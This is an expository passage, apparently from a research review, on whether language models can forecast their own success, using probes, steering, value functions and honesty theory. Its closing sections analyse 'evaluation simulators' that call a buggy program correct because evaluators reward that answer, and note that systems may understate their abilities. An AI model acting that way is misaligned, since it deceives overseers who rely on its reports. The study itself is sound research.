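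Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to a network is enough to produce this kind of self-description. Adding a single fixed direction to the network's internal activity reproduced nearly all of fine-tuning's effect on behaviour. One change could therefore alter both what a model does and how it describes itself, without the model observing its own behaviour. The effect was specific to each domain, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that it also weakens when a behaviour appears only after a trigger.

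These experiments changed models' dispositions. A model that usually writes insecure code may still be *able* to write secure code, and its description of its habits does not show whether it can. The equivalent test for capability would add or remove a skill and check whether the model's self-predictions changed accordingly.

The closest results come from training that damaged skills as a side effect. Yang and colleagues trained models on labels of their original abilities, and the models kept describing those abilities while losing them. Similarly, Yax and colleagues trained a network to forecast its accuracy, but the training left it unable to answer the questions, so its forecasts described the model as it was before training.

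In both cases, the training rewarded agreement with the old results, so the forecasts unsurprisingly did not reflect the loss of skill. In a fairer test, researchers would teach a model a new skill, or remove one, without training its self-reports. They could then compare its forecasts with those of an unaltered copy, on tasks that need the skill and on tasks that don't.

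## Signals of success inside the network and what the model reports

A model may forecast its success badly even when its network contains the information for a better forecast. Researchers look for that information in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each word or word fragment. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers in one of these lists. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known results, so that the sum tends to be high before successes and low before failures.

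Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, chose the weights in a simple way. They recorded the activations *h* at the end of each question, before the model had written any of its answer, and then let the model answer. Let μ<sub>1</sub> be the average activations before correct answers, μ<sub>0</sub> the average before wrong answers, and μ the midpoint between them. With *w* = μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>, the score for a new question is

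(*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before correct answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which is positive, so the probe predicts success. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

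Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained each probe only on trivia questions. For comparison, they asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly, and they trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone. The table gives the AUROC of each method for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type of question | Probe | Stated confidence | Classifier using the text |
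|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe beat stated confidence on all four kinds of factual question, including three that it had not seen in training. The text classifier did much worse on those three, so the probe was using information that the classifier did not get from the wording. That information may not have been specific to Llama, though. Ashuach and colleagues found that a second model's activations usually predict a model's success about as well as its own do. Facts that appear often in one model's training data may also appear often in another's. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers about birth years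 included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

On GSM8K the trivia probe was no better than chance, but probes trained directly on maths problems can predict success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report an average AUROC of 0.84 for such probes on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B across three benchmarks. The trivia probe seems to have found a signal about recalling facts, while success at maths seems to depend on different features of the model's activations.

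Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared how hard maths competition problems were for the model with how hard they were for students, using results from students who had sat the same competitions. Their probes predicted a problem's difficulty for students (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the probes' estimates of difficulty for the model predicted its failures better than the students' results did.

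These signals became harder to read when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting went from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was still there in a form that a weighted sum could not capture.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) studies programming. Di Cicco applied a linear probe to Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of 444 task descriptions, and it predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88. Longer descriptions tend to go with failure, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.84. But the tasks ranged from easy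 to hard, and Di Cicco did not control for their difficulty ratings, so much of the remaining predictive power could come from information about how hard the tasks are in general.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) makes the closest comparison between probes and the confidence models state before answering. Five open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, stated their chances of being correct before answering, and Kale probed their activations at the same point. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.61 for factual questions, 0.59 for maths and 0.56 for logic. The best probes scored 0.11, 0.05 and 0.09 higher. Their calibration error was also much lower on facts and logic, but barely lower on maths. Kale could not probe the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.61 for facts and maths and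 0.73 for logic.

The probe has an advantage in these comparisons because it learns from a long record of the model's successes and failures, while the model has to give a number without one. Some of the gap may therefore come from this difference in training. Yang and colleagues' models became much better at judging which questions they could solve once their training rewarded them for doing so.

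### Whether the network uses the signal

A probe can predict failure from activations that contain no estimate of failure. Suppose a network represents only that a question is about the 1948 Olympics. In the probe's training data, the model usually gets such questions wrong, so the probe learns to associate the topic with failure and gives those questions low scores. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns more generally that a probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes.

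One check is to compare attempts at the same question, which keeps topic and difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a small model solving logic puzzles. A probe read the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reasoning, in attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. But a language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was visible in the text.

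Changing a signal gives better evidence that a network uses it. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, *v* has at least some influence on that behaviour.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a direction that controls stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering. Steering the model while it rated its confidence, without solving the problems, moved that average down to 23% or up to 99%. The direction found by a probe for accuracy was almost perpendicular to the confidence direction, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical). Miao and Ungar conclude that the network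 contains a good estimate of its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

But perpendicular probes can carry the same information. If two numbers in the activations always had the same value, a probe reading only the first would be perpendicular to a probe reading only the second, yet the two would always agree. The cosine also rose to 0.26 when Miao and Ungar calculated the directions from differences between averages. Their practical result doesn't depend on the angle. They used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each stated confidence, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The activations therefore contained information that could improve the model's reports, though an outside program was needed to apply it.

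Confidence can also affect what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. Without steering, it declined 28% of them. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. To find the steering direction, they compared questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining with questions on which the preference was weaker. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the "decline" option.

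Kumaran and colleagues found an internal confidence signal that Gemma apparently used to decide whether to answer, but it was only slightly related to whether Gemma was right. A probe at the point where they steered the model could predict much of the variation in its stated confidence, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

A signal that reveals whether a model has succeeded may also be of no use in helping it succeed. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a program by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text. Their probes could tell passing programs from failing ones once the programs were written. When they steered one model towards the "passing" side of the probe, the share of programs that passed went from 43% to 39%. Steering the opposite way cut it to 30%. They suggest that a general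 pass-or-fail signal is too coarse to repair a program, since one program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm.

### Agents trained to predict their own reward

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, developers often build an estimate of future success into the agent. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from its current state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward is 1 for completing a task, and later rewards count in full, the value is the agent's probability of completing the task.

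Q-learning, a standard method, estimates a value Q(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max<sub>*b*</sub> Q(*s*′, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, so this estimate guides its behaviour by design, unlike a signal that a probe finds.

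The maximum in this formula tends to make the estimates too high. Suppose the next state offers two actions, one truly worth 1 and the other 0. The agent's estimate for each is off by 1, and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| Estimate for the action worth 1 | Estimate for the action worth 0 | Maximum | True worth of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
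| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.25** | **0.75** |

Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum averages 1.25 when the best action is worth only 1. This is the optimizer's curse again. Q-learning also uses the inflated maximum to update its estimate for the previous state, and that estimate affects the one for the state before it, so the errors can build up over a long task.

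Hado van Hasselt introduced *Double Q-learning* in 2010 to reduce this error. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub>, and learns them from different experiences. When it updates Q<sub>A</sub>, it uses Q<sub>A</sub> to pick the best action in the next state and Q<sub>B</sub> to say what that action is worth:

*r* + γ Q<sub>B</sub>(*s*′, argmax<sub>*b*</sub> Q<sub>A</sub>(*s*′, *b*)).

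If the errors in the two sets are independent, Q<sub>B</sub> is no more likely to overrate the chosen action than any other. In the example, its estimate averages 0.75, the last figure in the table. This underestimates the best action's value but equals what an agent choosing by Q<sub>A</sub> would get on average. In practice the errors are not fully independent, because each set learns partly from the other. TD3, a widely used algorithm from 2018, takes the lower of two estimates, which makes overestimation less likely but can cause underestimation.

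As with the theorems about regret, an agent needs only a correct ranking of actions to choose well. Adding 10 to the Q-value of every action in a state would not change the agent's choice, but the agent would then greatly overestimate its return.

Language models have no value function of this kind unless developers add one, but they may learn something similar. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B. They used dialogues in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. For attempts made after the player had discovered the rule, they compared Qwen's activations just after the words that satisfied it with those just before. They call the direction of the difference the value axis.

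The axis also affected Qwen's behaviour on competition maths problems, which are unrelated to the game. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and less likely to go back and correct itself. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, the same steering made the model say yes less often, so it was not simply making the model agree. By contrast, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a direction for committing to an answer instead of backtracking did not transfer to stated confidence. The two results may differ because the researchers constructed their directions differently.

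A model's position on the value axis can also rise for reasons unrelated to success. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the preferred word tended to score higher on the axis after training. When told to use their preferred words in the names of functions and variables, these models wrote fewer explanatory comments in their code, as they did when steered towards high value. The training had apparently made them act more confident without improving their programming.

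### Rewarding honest answers

Even if a network contains a good estimate of its chance of success, its training may not reward it for reporting that estimate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general problem, which is how to train a system to report what it believes about facts that its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this general problem in 2021.

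They represent the training with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows connect chance events, the system's decision and its reward. An arrow into the decision means the system has that information when it chooses its answer. Developers can base the reward only on what they observe, so no arrow runs directly from a hidden fact to the reward.

In one of their examples, a system has to say whether a program is correct. Its answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability, even if it is wrong. Honesty in this sense is less demanding than calibration. A system that puts its chances of doing a task at 51% and one that puts them at 99% would both be honest in answering that they can do it.

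If the feedback is always correct, it rewards honesty. Suppose a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0. The system's expected reward for an answer is then the probability it assigns to that answer, so it does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to determine the fact, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that a system with low regret under many changes to its environment must have a nearly accurate model of that environment. The proof covers almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the system's answer affects only its reward.

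Real evaluators make mistakes, and the system may learn to predict them. Suppose it is 90% sure that a program contains a subtle bug. The engineer who checks its answers notices such bugs one time in ten and never reports a bug that isn't there. If the system says there is a bug, the engineer agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it says the program is correct, the engineer agrees with probability 0.91, so the dishonest answer earns far more reward on average. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for a system that gives the answers its evaluator would judge true. They prove, under the same restrictions, that if an evaluator makes such predictable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

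Their impossibility theorem concerns the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training.

| Program | Evaluator's verdict | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: obvious bug | bug | bug | bug |
| In training: no bug | correct | correct | correct |
| After training: subtle bug | correct | bug | correct |

The two systems give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only later, on a program the evaluator gets wrong. If the training method does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no method of this kind, using only feedback on a system's behaviour, is guaranteed to produce an honest system.

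The theorem doesn't establish how likely an evaluation simulator is. A training method might favour honest systems for another reason, such as honesty being easier to learn. A method could also examine activations, which may differ between two systems that behave alike. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. A system may also have reasons to understate its abilities.

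Questions about ability are often easier to check than questions about hidden facts, because developers can let the system attempt the task and see whether it succeeds, as Barkan and colleagues did with short programs. But success is hard to verify for some tasks, such as writing a long legal analysis or a program that may have subtle security flaws. A system asked whether it can do such a task might learn to predict whether people would approve of the result, and a probe trained on those people's verdicts could learn the same thing.
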